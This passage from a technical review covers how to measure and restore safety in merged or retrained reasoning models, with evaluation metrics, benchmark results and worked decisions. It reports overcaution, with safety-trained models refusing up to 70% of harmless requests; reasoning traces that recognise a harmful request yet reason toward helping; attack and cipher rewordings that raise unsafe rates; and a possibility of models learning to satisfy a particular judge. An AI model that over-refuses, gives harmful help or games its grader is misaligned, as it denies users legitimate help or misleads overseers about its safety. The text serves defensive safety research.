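|---|---|
| Harmful requests, with trace and answer judged separately | Harmful instructions in the trace before a refusal, or a harmful answer after a trace that decided to refuse |
| Share of responses that contain an answer | Missing answers that look like refusals |
| Several sampled responses per prompt | Rankings that change when the test is repeated |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Refusal of anything that sounds suspicious |
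| Reworded requests and attacks | Refusals that depend on familiar wording |
| Hard problems, each run many times | Reasoning losses that easy problems don't reveal |
| Trace length and closing markers | A model that has stopped reasoning, or can't stop |

As in the search for α, the reasoning model θ_R and the safety donor need the same tests as the repaired model, under the same conditions, including the token limit.

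### Judging the trace and the answer

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its trace, so a final refusal doesn't help if the trace has already given harmful instructions. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite failure, in which the trace concludes that the model should refuse but the answer is harmful. The late drop in the refusal signal that Yin and colleagues found would produce this pattern.

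Latif and colleagues define three unsafe rates to cover these cases, along with a measure of missing answers:

- **Ans** = unsafe final answers ÷ final answers recorded.
- **Any** = responses with an unsafe trace, an unsafe answer or both ÷ all responses. The judge reads the trace and the answer in separate calls.
- **Full** = responses judged unsafe when the judge reads trace and answer together ÷ all responses.
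- **Answer coverage** = final answers recorded ÷ all responses.

When each prompt has several responses, each unsafe rate is averaged within prompts and then across them. Ans excludes any prompt that never received an answer.

| Trace | Answer | Ans | Any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | Safe | Unsafe |
| Harmless | Harmful | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmful | Missing | Not counted | Unsafe |
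| Harmless | Missing | Not counted | Safe |

Full should agree with Any in all four cases, but a judge can miss an unsafe answer when it evaluates the whole response at once. In 1,600 responses from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, the judge labelled 262 final answers unsafe but only 247 full responses. For 41 responses, it labelled the final answer unsafe but the full response safe. Any requires an extra call to the judge but is the better measure for deciding whether to release a model.

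Checking only a model's answers can miss most of a safety loss. When Latif and colleagues turned on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, Ans rose by 1.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.0535), but Any rose by a statistically significant 5.2 points.

The judge in these experiments saw at most the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of a text, so it could miss harmful material in the middle of a long trace. Splitting the trace into overlapping pieces and judging each one avoids this. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) goes further and classifies every sentence. A sentence counts as safety-aware only if it recognises the harmful intent and uses that recognition to avoid helping. This strict definition suits reasoning models because Yong and Bach found traces in which the model recognised that a request was illegal but then reasoned its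 way to helping.

### Missing answers

Every unsafe rate should be reported with its coverage, the share of prompts that received a final answer. Latif and colleagues gave VibeThinker-3B the 1,200 public prompts of AILuminate, a set of harmful requests, and recorded a final answer for only 765 of them (63.8%). Of those answers, 140 were unsafe, so Ans was 18.3%. Counting the 435 missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 140 out of 1,200, or 11.7%, without any change in the model's behaviour. If every missing answer had been harmful, the rate would have been 47.9%.

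Answers were missing when the model never closed its reasoning trace. Of these unclosed traces, 87% repeated the same long passage at least three times. Their median length was about 58,000 characters, compared with 4,300 for responses that closed the trace. The cause was probably greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token and can get stuck in a loop. When the team sampled tokens with some randomness instead, the same model answered 97.1% of the time on a smaller set of prompts, even with a lower token limit. Developers should test with the sampling settings that users are likely to have.

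### Several responses per prompt

One greedy response per prompt is not enough to compare the safety of models, because greedy decoding can give different outputs from run to run, even though it is supposed to give the same output every time. Latif and colleagues ran the same greedy test twice on 200 harmful prompts, comparing VibeThinker-3B with three safety-trained versions of it. In one run, a safety-trained version gave 20 unsafe responses and the original gave 14. In the other, the same version gave 11, the fewest of the four models, and the original gave 20.

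At most one response in a hundred was identical in the two runs. Paired responses typically matched for the first 400 or 500 characters and then diverged. Tiny rounding differences would cause this, since a single changed token changes the rest of a long trace. Inconsistent judging doesn't explain the difference between the runs, because the judge's repeated verdicts on the same text were unanimous in 98.67% of cases.

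For the main comparison, the team therefore sampled eight responses to each prompt. The version that had changed places was about as unsafe as the original, with a difference of −0.2 points (95% interval −1.9 to +1.6).

Extra responses remove only part of the error. Let p be the chance that a model responds unsafely to a given prompt, and K the number of responses per prompt. The variance of a prompt's average score is

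(variance of p across prompts) + (average of p(1−p)) / K.

Raising K shrinks the second term but not the first. If a model always complies with some requests and always refuses the rest, p(1−p) is zero for every prompt, and repeating prompts adds no information. The error calculation therefore has to treat the 200 prompts as the sample, because the 1,600 responses are not independent observations.

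### Choosing and checking the judge

An unsafe rate also depends heavily on the judge. Latif and colleagues had three language models judge the same responses, and these judges labelled about 23%, 16% and 11% of them unsafe. On SORRY-Bench, the team's usual judge gave VibeThinker-3B an unsafe rate of 14.5%, while the benchmark's own judge, which applies a different rule, gave 38.5%. The first three judges ranked model checkpoints in nearly the same order, so comparisons between checkpoints are more trustworthy than absolute rates. A limit such as "at most 10% unsafe" means little unless the developer names the judge.

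Adding a second automated judge doesn't always make scoring more accurate. Ma and colleagues counted a response as harmful only if two judges agreed, and checked this rule against 100 responses that they had labelled by hand. The rule's agreement with the hand labels, corrected for chance, was 0.66 out of 1, compared with 0.78 for the better judge alone. A developer can do the same check in an afternoon. If one judge helped to choose the merge, the final test should include a different one, since the search may have favoured merges that benefit from the first judge's mistakes.

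### Harmless requests

A safety repair can easily make a model refuse too much, and a badly designed test won't detect this. Latif and colleagues tried 32 harmless requests and found no unsafe responses, but their judge also counted refusals as safe, so the result doesn't measure over-refusal. They acknowledge this and recommend XSTest, whose harmless requests sound like harmful ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested reasoning models on 150 harmless XSTest prompts before and after safety training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 0.8% of them before training and up to 12.0% afterward, depending on the version. For Qwen3-14B, the rate rose from 2.7% to as much as 14.7%. These increases may be underestimates, because the training data included 100 other harmless XSTest prompts.

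Ordinary instructions are a weaker test of over-refusal. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses 500 from the Alpaca dataset, which would reveal a model that refuses almost everything but probably not one that refuses any request containing the word "kill". The paper also combines refusals of harmful and harmless requests into an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and the share of its refusals that are of harmful requests.

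A combined score can hide the problem the test is meant to find. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, a model that refuses everything has an F1 score of 0.67, and so does a model that refuses half the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Reporting separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests makes the difference visible.

### Keeping refusals but losing judgement

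Choudhary and colleagues merged two versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT in equal shares, one that grades harm and one that refuses. Their experiment shows that a high refusal rate can be misleading.

| Model | Harm-level accuracy (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Harm-grading version | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusing version | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
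| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Every merge would pass a test that used only harmful requests, but the merges also refused 19–27% of harmless requests, compared with about 7% for the original model, and could hardly grade harm at all. The team attributes this to the relative size of the two updates, which were nearly at right angles (cosine 0.011), but the refusal update was several times as long as the other.

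To test this explanation, the researchers retrained the refusing version on 9,000 examples instead of about 262,000, which made its largest weight changes much rarer. The linear, SLERP and TIES merges still scored 10.5% or less on harm levels. The DARE-TIES merge reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%, about the same as the original Gemma's. The size of the weight changes therefore seems to matter, but making the updates more equal did not produce a merge with both skills.

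Guessing among the four harm levels would score 25%, and the original Gemma scored 0.3%, so most of these models were probably not giving a valid label. The merges had lost the ability to do the grading task, but they may still have been able to tell mild harm from severe harm. In the last column, the harm-grading version refused no harmless requests, but it may have replied with a grade instead of helping. The judge in an over-refusal test should therefore check that the response is useful.

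The experiment used 1-billion-parameter models without reasoning training, and nobody has repeated it on long-reasoning models. Still, the result gives developers good reason to measure over-refusal after any merge in which the safety update is much larger than the reasoning update.

### Attacks and rewordings

Most safety benchmarks send each harmful request once, in fixed wording. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma and colleagues compared this kind of test with attacks that disguise a request or search for wording the model won't refuse. They tested all 120 merges on fixed requests but attacked only some of them. They then added three more starting models, none of them long-reasoning models, to see whether their results held.

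The table shows unsafe rates for merges that added a mathematics skill at the same strength. There were 400 fixed requests, and the attack used 50 of them.

| Starting model | Fixed requests (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 22–24 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14 | 14 |

Safety on fixed requests did not predict safety under attack. The Gemma merge looked the safest of the five on fixed requests but gave harmful answers to 60% of requests under attack, while Phi-4-mini was no worse than before. The original Gemma model gave harmful answers to 64% under the same attack, so merging didn't cause the weakness. A developer who attacks only the merged model could easily conclude that it did.

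Testing with one kind of attack isn't enough either. A different attack succeeded on only 4% of requests to the same Gemma merge. Results from 50 requests are also imprecise, so a measured rate of 48% has a 95% interval from 35% to 61%. Any measured rate is a lower limit on what a more determined attacker could achieve.

Long-reasoning models can also appear safe on plain questions but fail under attack. When Zhang and colleagues sent Qwen3-14B 50 harmful questions, it gave unsafe responses to 4% when they were asked plainly and to 84% and 92% under two kinds of attack. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on safe responses from DeepSeek-R1 cut its unsafe rate from 60% to 20% on plain questions, but only from 66% to 54% under the stronger attack. Testing a merged model only on plain questions could likewise overstate how much safety the merge restored.

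Testing with reworded requests takes less effort. Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles, including persuasive phrasing, translations and ciphers. As scored by the benchmark's own judge, VibeThinker-3B complied with 38.5% of the original requests, an average of 29.0% across the styles and 58.8% in the worst style. The average is misleadingly low because a model that can't decode a cipher fails to comply without refusing, so the figure for the worst style is more useful.

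### Hard reasoning problems

Commonly used AIME sets, such as AIME24 and AIME25, have only 30 problems each, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 repeated evaluations of nine models on small mathematics benchmarks, with standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The top of that range looks too high for AIME24, because random variation on 30 independent problems can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. Even a standard deviation of 5 points is larger than the reasoning loss most developers would accept.

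Running each problem many times and averaging reduces this noise. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) gives standard deviations for one model's average score on AIME24. The last column is the resulting 95% margin for the difference between two models, assuming both vary by the same amount.

| Runs per problem | Standard deviation (points) | Margin for a difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | ±5.0 |
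| 32 | 1.2 | ±3.3 |
| 64 | 0.7 | ±1.9 |

A developer needs more than 32 runs of every problem on each model to detect a three-point loss in accuracy. With eight runs per problem on AIME24, *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports standard deviations of about 2 to 6 points across two measures, average accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once in the eight runs.

Repeated runs still cover only 30 problems, and adding AIME25 brings the total to 60. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes that results differ a lot from year to year, so a developer can't fairly compare one model's AIME24 score with another's AIME25 score. A developer can also get more questions by changing the numbers in existing ones. *VAR-MATH* (2025) turned 24 of the AIME24 problems into 126 variants, which made scores more stable. But variants of the same problem test much the same skill, so the 126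 variants don't count as 126 separate problems.

### Trace length and closure

A merged model can become worse at mathematics because it gives wrong answers or because it runs out of tokens before answering, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. According to *When are likely answers right?* (2026), Qwen3 models often did worse with reasoning turned on, mostly because they reached the token limit inside the trace and never answered. The same thing happened to one safety-trained version of VibeThinker-3B, which failed 16 mathematics problems that the original had solved and gave no final answer to 14 of them.

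For each model, the developer should record how many responses open a trace, close it and give an answer, how many reach the token limit, and the median trace length. These figures should be recorded separately for the mathematics problems and the harmful requests, since a model may finish its traces on one and loop on the other. A merge that keeps its accuracy with slightly shorter traces is probably fine, and Lan and colleagues found several that were more accurate than the thinking model and used fewer tokens. A sudden drop in length suggests that the model has stopped reasoning, even if it still does well on easier problems.

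Trace length also affects safety results. Yamaguchi and colleagues showed that a fixed reasoning trace largely determines whether a model refuses, so a merged model that no longer writes traces may refuse in a different way from the reasoning model it came from. Safety scores measured with reasoning turned off don't apply when it is turned on.

### A worked decision

In this invented example, a developer has added a safety vector to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. The unrepaired model has an Any rate of 31% and refuses 3% of harmless lookalike requests. Before running the final test, the developer sets seven limits and decides that the merge will pass only if all seven 95% intervals fall entirely within their limits.

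The test uses 400 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones, with eight responses to each. It also uses 100 requests under attack, and 120 competition problems that each model attempts 32 times. None of these requests or problems were used to choose the merge.

When a rate is based on several responses per prompt, the developer averages the results for each prompt and finds the standard deviation s of those averages. With n prompts, the interval is the mean ± 1.96 × s/√n. The harmless requests have a mean refusal rate of 12.0% and s = 28 points, so the margin is 1.96 × 28/√250, or 3.5 points. For the reasoning test, the developer applies the same formula to the difference between the two models on each problem. Each attack has a single yes-or-no result, so the attack test uses a Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions. The developer finds the interval for median trace length by repeatedly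 resampling the problems.

| Test | Limit set beforehand | Result (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unsafe rate | At most 10% | 6.0% (4.2 to 7.8) | Pass |
| Answer coverage, harmful requests | At least 97% | 98.5% (97.8 to 99.2) | Pass |
| Harmless requests refused | At most 10% | 12.0% (8.5 to 15.5) | Fail |
| Unsafe rate under attack | At most 25% | 14.0% (8.5 to 22.1) | Pass |
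| Accuracy lost on hard problems | At most 3 points | 1.0 point (−0.8 to 2.8) | Pass |
| Answer coverage, hard problems | At least 97% | 98.6% (97.7 to 99.5) | Pass |
| Median trace length, compared with θ_R | At least 70% | 84% (80 to 88) | Pass |

The merge passes the reasoning test only because the test has 120 problems. The standard deviation of the differences is 10 points, so the margin of error is 1.8 points. With 30 problems and the same spread, it would be 3.6 points, and the merge would have failed even with no measured loss.

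The developer rejects the merge. It cut the unsafe rate by about four-fifths with little loss of reasoning ability, but the developer does not relax the 10% limit on over-refusal in response. The true refusal rate could be below 10%, since the interval extends down to 8.5%, but the rule requires evidence that the rate is below the limit. The developer goes back to the search, tries a smaller multiplier λ, and sets aside new prompts for the next final test.

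## Choosing between a merge and further safety training

A developer whose merges keep failing the final test, or who has no suitable donor, can train the reasoning model θ_R on safety instead. Huang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced reasoning accuracy, but the reported losses are much smaller for several later methods. Training may even be the better option to try first, depending on the checkpoints, data and hardware available.

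Published scores aren't enough to choose between a merge and further safety training, because the studies measure different things. Even before any repair, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 60.0% of AIME24 in the ReasonAny comparison, 49.2% in Zhang and colleagues' study, and 46.3% in *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025). Safety scores are even harder to compare, because the harmful requests and judges also differ. The useful comparisons are between models within one study, but the main comparisons in the training studies below don't include a merged model.

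### Fine-tuning on safety data

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses and 100 harmless requests. In one version, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the safe responses and was instructed to refuse immediately, without considering other ways to help. Each unsafe rate below is an average over plain questions and two kinds of attack, and each reasoning score is an average over MATH-500, AIME24 and a programming test.

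| Model | Unsafe rate (%) | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.3 → 6.7 | 58.4 → 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.0 → 6.0 | 47.2 → 41.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0 → 6.7 | 80.0 → 76.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 52.0 → 3.3 | 73.5 → 73.4 |

Two models lost almost nothing and the other two lost 3 to 5 points. The loss also depends on the data. With responses written under milder instructions, the Llama model's reasoning average fell only to 46.3, but its unsafe rate was higher, at 10.7%.

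Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspect that safety training harms reasoning because the examples come from another model or from people. Imitating them pulls the model away from its own way of writing, even on mathematics. Their method, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), has three steps:

1. Ask the model that needs the repair to restate each safety trace, and separately each answer, in its own words.
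2. Discard a restatement if it runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, and keep the original text in its place.
3. Fine-tune the model on the result.

The test used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, and three existing datasets. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning on the original text with fine-tuning on the rewritten text.

| Dataset | Reasoning average: original text | Rewritten | Unsafe rate (%): original text | Rewritten |
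|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s1.1-7B) | 57.8 | – | 61.7 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Training on the rewritten DirectRefusal text left reasoning accuracy 30.2 points higher than training on the original, but still 9.1 points below its level before the training. Similarly, s1.1-32B's average fell from 68.4 to 47.0 with the original text and to 60.1 with the rewritten text.

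The size of these losses is uncertain because the scores seem to depend on something besides reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.2% on MATH-500 in this set-up, while Mou and colleagues measured 71.2% for an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The test also allowed only 5,000 tokens for the trace and answer together, which would cut off many long solutions.

The best result came from training a low-rank adapter on the rewritten text. Reasoning did not fall (59.2 on average), and only 1.3% of responses were unsafe. But the control for this experiment looks wrong. The adapter trained on the original text has the same score as the untreated model on five of the eight tests, including all three used to calculate the average unsafe rate. Either it learned almost nothing or the table contains copied numbers. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's adapters kept most of the reasoning ability when trained on the original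 DirectRefusal text, so using an adapter may matter more than rewriting the data.

### Ten examples

Xie and colleagues also tried fine-tuning s1.1-7B on ten examples. The average unsafe rate fell from 61.7% to 1.8% with STAR-1, 10.7% with DirectRefusal and 11.6% with R1-ACT. They conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has, which fits the earlier evidence that reasoning models still recognise harmful requests.

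However, the three models trained on ten examples refused between 48% and 70% of the harmless requests in XSTest, while the untreated model refused none. With R1-ACT, the rate was 56.2% after ten examples but 18.8% after the full 959. The full dataset includes harmless requests, while the ten sampled examples were all harmful requests. A developer with very little data should therefore include some examples of the model helping.

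### Reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning works less well when the training text doesn't suit the model. Jia and colleagues found that fine-tuning on STAR-1, a dataset with traces generated by DeepSeek-R1, raised the safety score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same dataset raised the score of Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02, although Granite started from a higher score.

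In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses instead. Jia and colleagues used only the requests from STAR-1 and had the model answer them. A separate network, called a reward model, scored each response, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. Higher numbers are better in every column below.

| Model | AttaQ safety | AIR-Bench safety | GPQA | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
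| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.24 | 46.30 |
| + fine-tuning on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.54 | 46.88 |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.68 | 49.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.53 | 74.22 |
| + fine-tuning on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.79 | 74.69 |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.33 | 75.16 |

Neither method damaged reasoning much. Reinforcement learning scored higher on GPQA with the first model and lower with the second, but differences of one or two points on 198 questions are too small to show which method is better.

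The safety advantage is clearer on AIR-Bench, but the benchmark measures the share of risky requests that a model refuses, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Jia and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, and they acknowledge that they didn't test targeted attacks. Their results show that the choice of data can matter more than the choice of method. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on SafeChain made the model less safe, lowering its AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49.

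### Evolution strategies with a pull toward the starting weights

Latif and colleagues developed a method that needs no gradients and only 30 training requests, half of them harmful. They call it ESPG, for evolution strategies with a post-training guardrail. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the current weights θ_t and add different random noise, ε_i, to each.
2. Have each copy answer ten of the training requests, and average the rewards for its responses.
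3. Rescale the 30 averages to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Call the results z_i, and compute the direction g_t = (1/30) Σ z_i ε_i, which favours the noise that led to good responses.
4. Update the weights:

   θ_{t+1} = θ_t + ηg_t − ηκ(θ_t − θ_R).

Here η is the step size and κ is the strength of the pull toward θ_R (α and λ in the paper). With the published settings, ηκ is 0.005, so the last term moves the weights 0.5% of the way back to θ_R in every round. This is a tiny interpolation toward the reasoning model instead of a safety donor. The pull gradually shrinks old changes, and by round 150 less than half of the first round's change is left.

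A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, grades the answer and the trace from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful). For a harmful request, the reward is

0.75 × (5 − answer grade)/4 + 0.25 × (5 − trace grade)/4.

A clean refusal after a fully harmful trace therefore gets a reward of 0.75. For harmless requests, the reward rises with helpfulness, and a response without a final answer gets no reward. This discourages blanket refusals and endless traces as well as harmful help.

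During training, the model also receives a "guardrail" system prompt that tells it to refuse harmful requests. Without this prompt, a model might answer some requests unsafely every time, leaving no safe response to reward. For the final test, the team removed the prompt and collected eight responses to each of 200 harmful requests. The unsafe rates below come from judging the trace and answer together.

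| VibeThinker-3B | Unsafe rate (%) | Change (95% interval) | MATH-200 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 15.4 | – | 93.0 |
| ESPG | 9.9 | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) | 92.5 |
| Same method without the pull | 13.8 | −1.7 (−3.9 to +0.4) | 91.5 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 15.2 | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) | 88.0 |

ESPG cut the unsafe rate by about a third, and the model solved one fewer mathematics problem out of 200. The pull seems to matter, because the version without it was 3.8 points less safe with the same data, reward and random seed. The GRPO result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because that run used 1,000 requests instead of 30 and generated 19,200 responses instead of 90,000.

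These results come from one model and one training run per method. The same judge, applying nearly the same criteria, supplied the rewards and scored the test, so the model may have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. Scores from SORRY-Bench's own judge are some evidence against this, since compliance fell from 38.5% to 19.0% on the original requests and from 58.8% to 23.4% in the worst rewording style. However, Latif and colleagues warn that the settings behind these figures may not match. They also tried earlier versions on the same 200 test requests, and they didn't measure over-refusal.

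A merge would have been a natural baseline for ESPG. Qwen2.5-3B, which the team describes as VibeThinker's starting model, had an unsafe rate of 10.5% on the same test, so ESPG made VibeThinker about as safe as its predecessor. If safety changed in proportion to α, a merge of the two models would reach 10.5% only at α = 1, where none of the reasoning training is left. But Farn and colleagues found that scores don't always change linearly when ordinary models are averaged, so a merge would have to be tested directly to see whether it does as well as ESPG.

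### Steering during generation

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model writes. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) describes SafeThink, which checks each step of the model's reasoning with a safety classifier. If a step scores below a threshold, SafeThink rejects it, inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and lets the model continue. Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough to restore safety.

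SafeThink reduced the average success rate of attacks on reasoning models that accept images from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on visual mathematics stayed at about 63.5%. Responses took around 4% longer. Ghosal and colleagues didn't test text-only models. SafeThink suits a developer who runs the model as a service, but it doesn't protect released weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without SafeThink.

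### What each option needs

| Option | Models needed besides θ_R | Safety data | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge with an existing donor | A safe relative that matches θ_R | None, except for testing | Minutes |
| Fine-tuning | None | About 1,000 requests with responses, some of them harmless | A short training run; an adapter can fit on one GPU |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten text | None | The same | The same, plus one pass to rewrite the data |
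| Reinforcement learning | A reward model | Requests only | Repeated generation and training |
| ESPG | A judge | 30 requests | 90,000 responses, but no more GPU memory than running the model |
| SafeThink | A safety classifier | None for training | Extra checks during every response |

All the options except SafeThink require access to the weights. ESPG saves memory more than computation. Latif and colleagues estimate that ESPG took 3.7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, compared with 4.4 × 10¹⁷ for GRPO. This excludes the judge, which had to grade most harmful responses twice.

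Merging takes minutes, is easy to undo and needs no safety data if a good donor exists. It saves less compute than it seems to, because every repair needs testing. The final test in the earlier worked example generates about 9,000 responses per model, many of them long, whereas five passes through 1,000 short training examples process only 5,000 texts. Searching over several values of α adds more testing.

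A developer who keeps a copy of θ_R can reverse any repair, but merging also lets them rebuild the model at a different strength within minutes.

The main objection to merging is that many reasoning models lack a suitable related model to merge with. Merging has also lowered reasoning scores in tests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman, Zhang and colleagues, and Jia and colleagues all found ways to safety-train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B without lowering its AIME24 score, whereas merging with ReasonAny cut that score by nearly half. Mismatched ancestry may explain part of that loss, so the comparison favours training for this model but doesn't show that training is better in general.

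A merge can also work better than further training when the donor has had better safety training than the developer could provide. Thakkar and colleagues' medical expert is an example, though it is an ordinary model without long reasoning.

### Which to try first

A merge is a sensible first attempt when the reasoning model has a true safety-aligned predecessor that passes the safety and over-refusal tests. It also suits developers who have no safety data or can't train a model of that size. Testing a few values of α is enough to see whether any average comes close to the targets. If none does, there is little reason to keep refining the merge.

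Without such a predecessor, as with the smaller DeepSeek distillations, starting with a low-rank adapter and about 1,000 examples, including harmless requests, makes more sense. If the adapter weakens reasoning too much, rewriting the examples in the model's own style takes little extra work. Reinforcement learning takes more, but is worth it when the available examples don't suit the model and a good reward model is available. ESPG suits a developer who can run the model but can't train it with gradients, though the evidence for it comes from a single case. SafeThink can serve as a stopgap on a hosted model while the developer works on the weights.

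### Combining the two

A developer can also train first and merge afterwards by averaging θ_R with its own safety-trained copy. This scales down the safety update, and the two models are certain to match in shape and lineage because one was trained from the other. Averaging may help when training has made the model safe but has weakened its reasoning too much or made it refuse too often.

The reverse order, a merge followed by a short training run, is harder to judge because the training studies above all started from unmerged reasoning models. It is most plausible when the merged model stays above the reasoning floor but narrowly misses the safety target, since a short run on refusals is unlikely to restore lost reasoning. To find out whether the merge helped, the developer should give θ_R the same training and compare the results. With DGR, the merged model should rewrite the examples itself,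 since its style may differ from θ_R's. With ESPG, the pull should be toward the merged weights, because a pull toward θ_R would gradually undo the merge.
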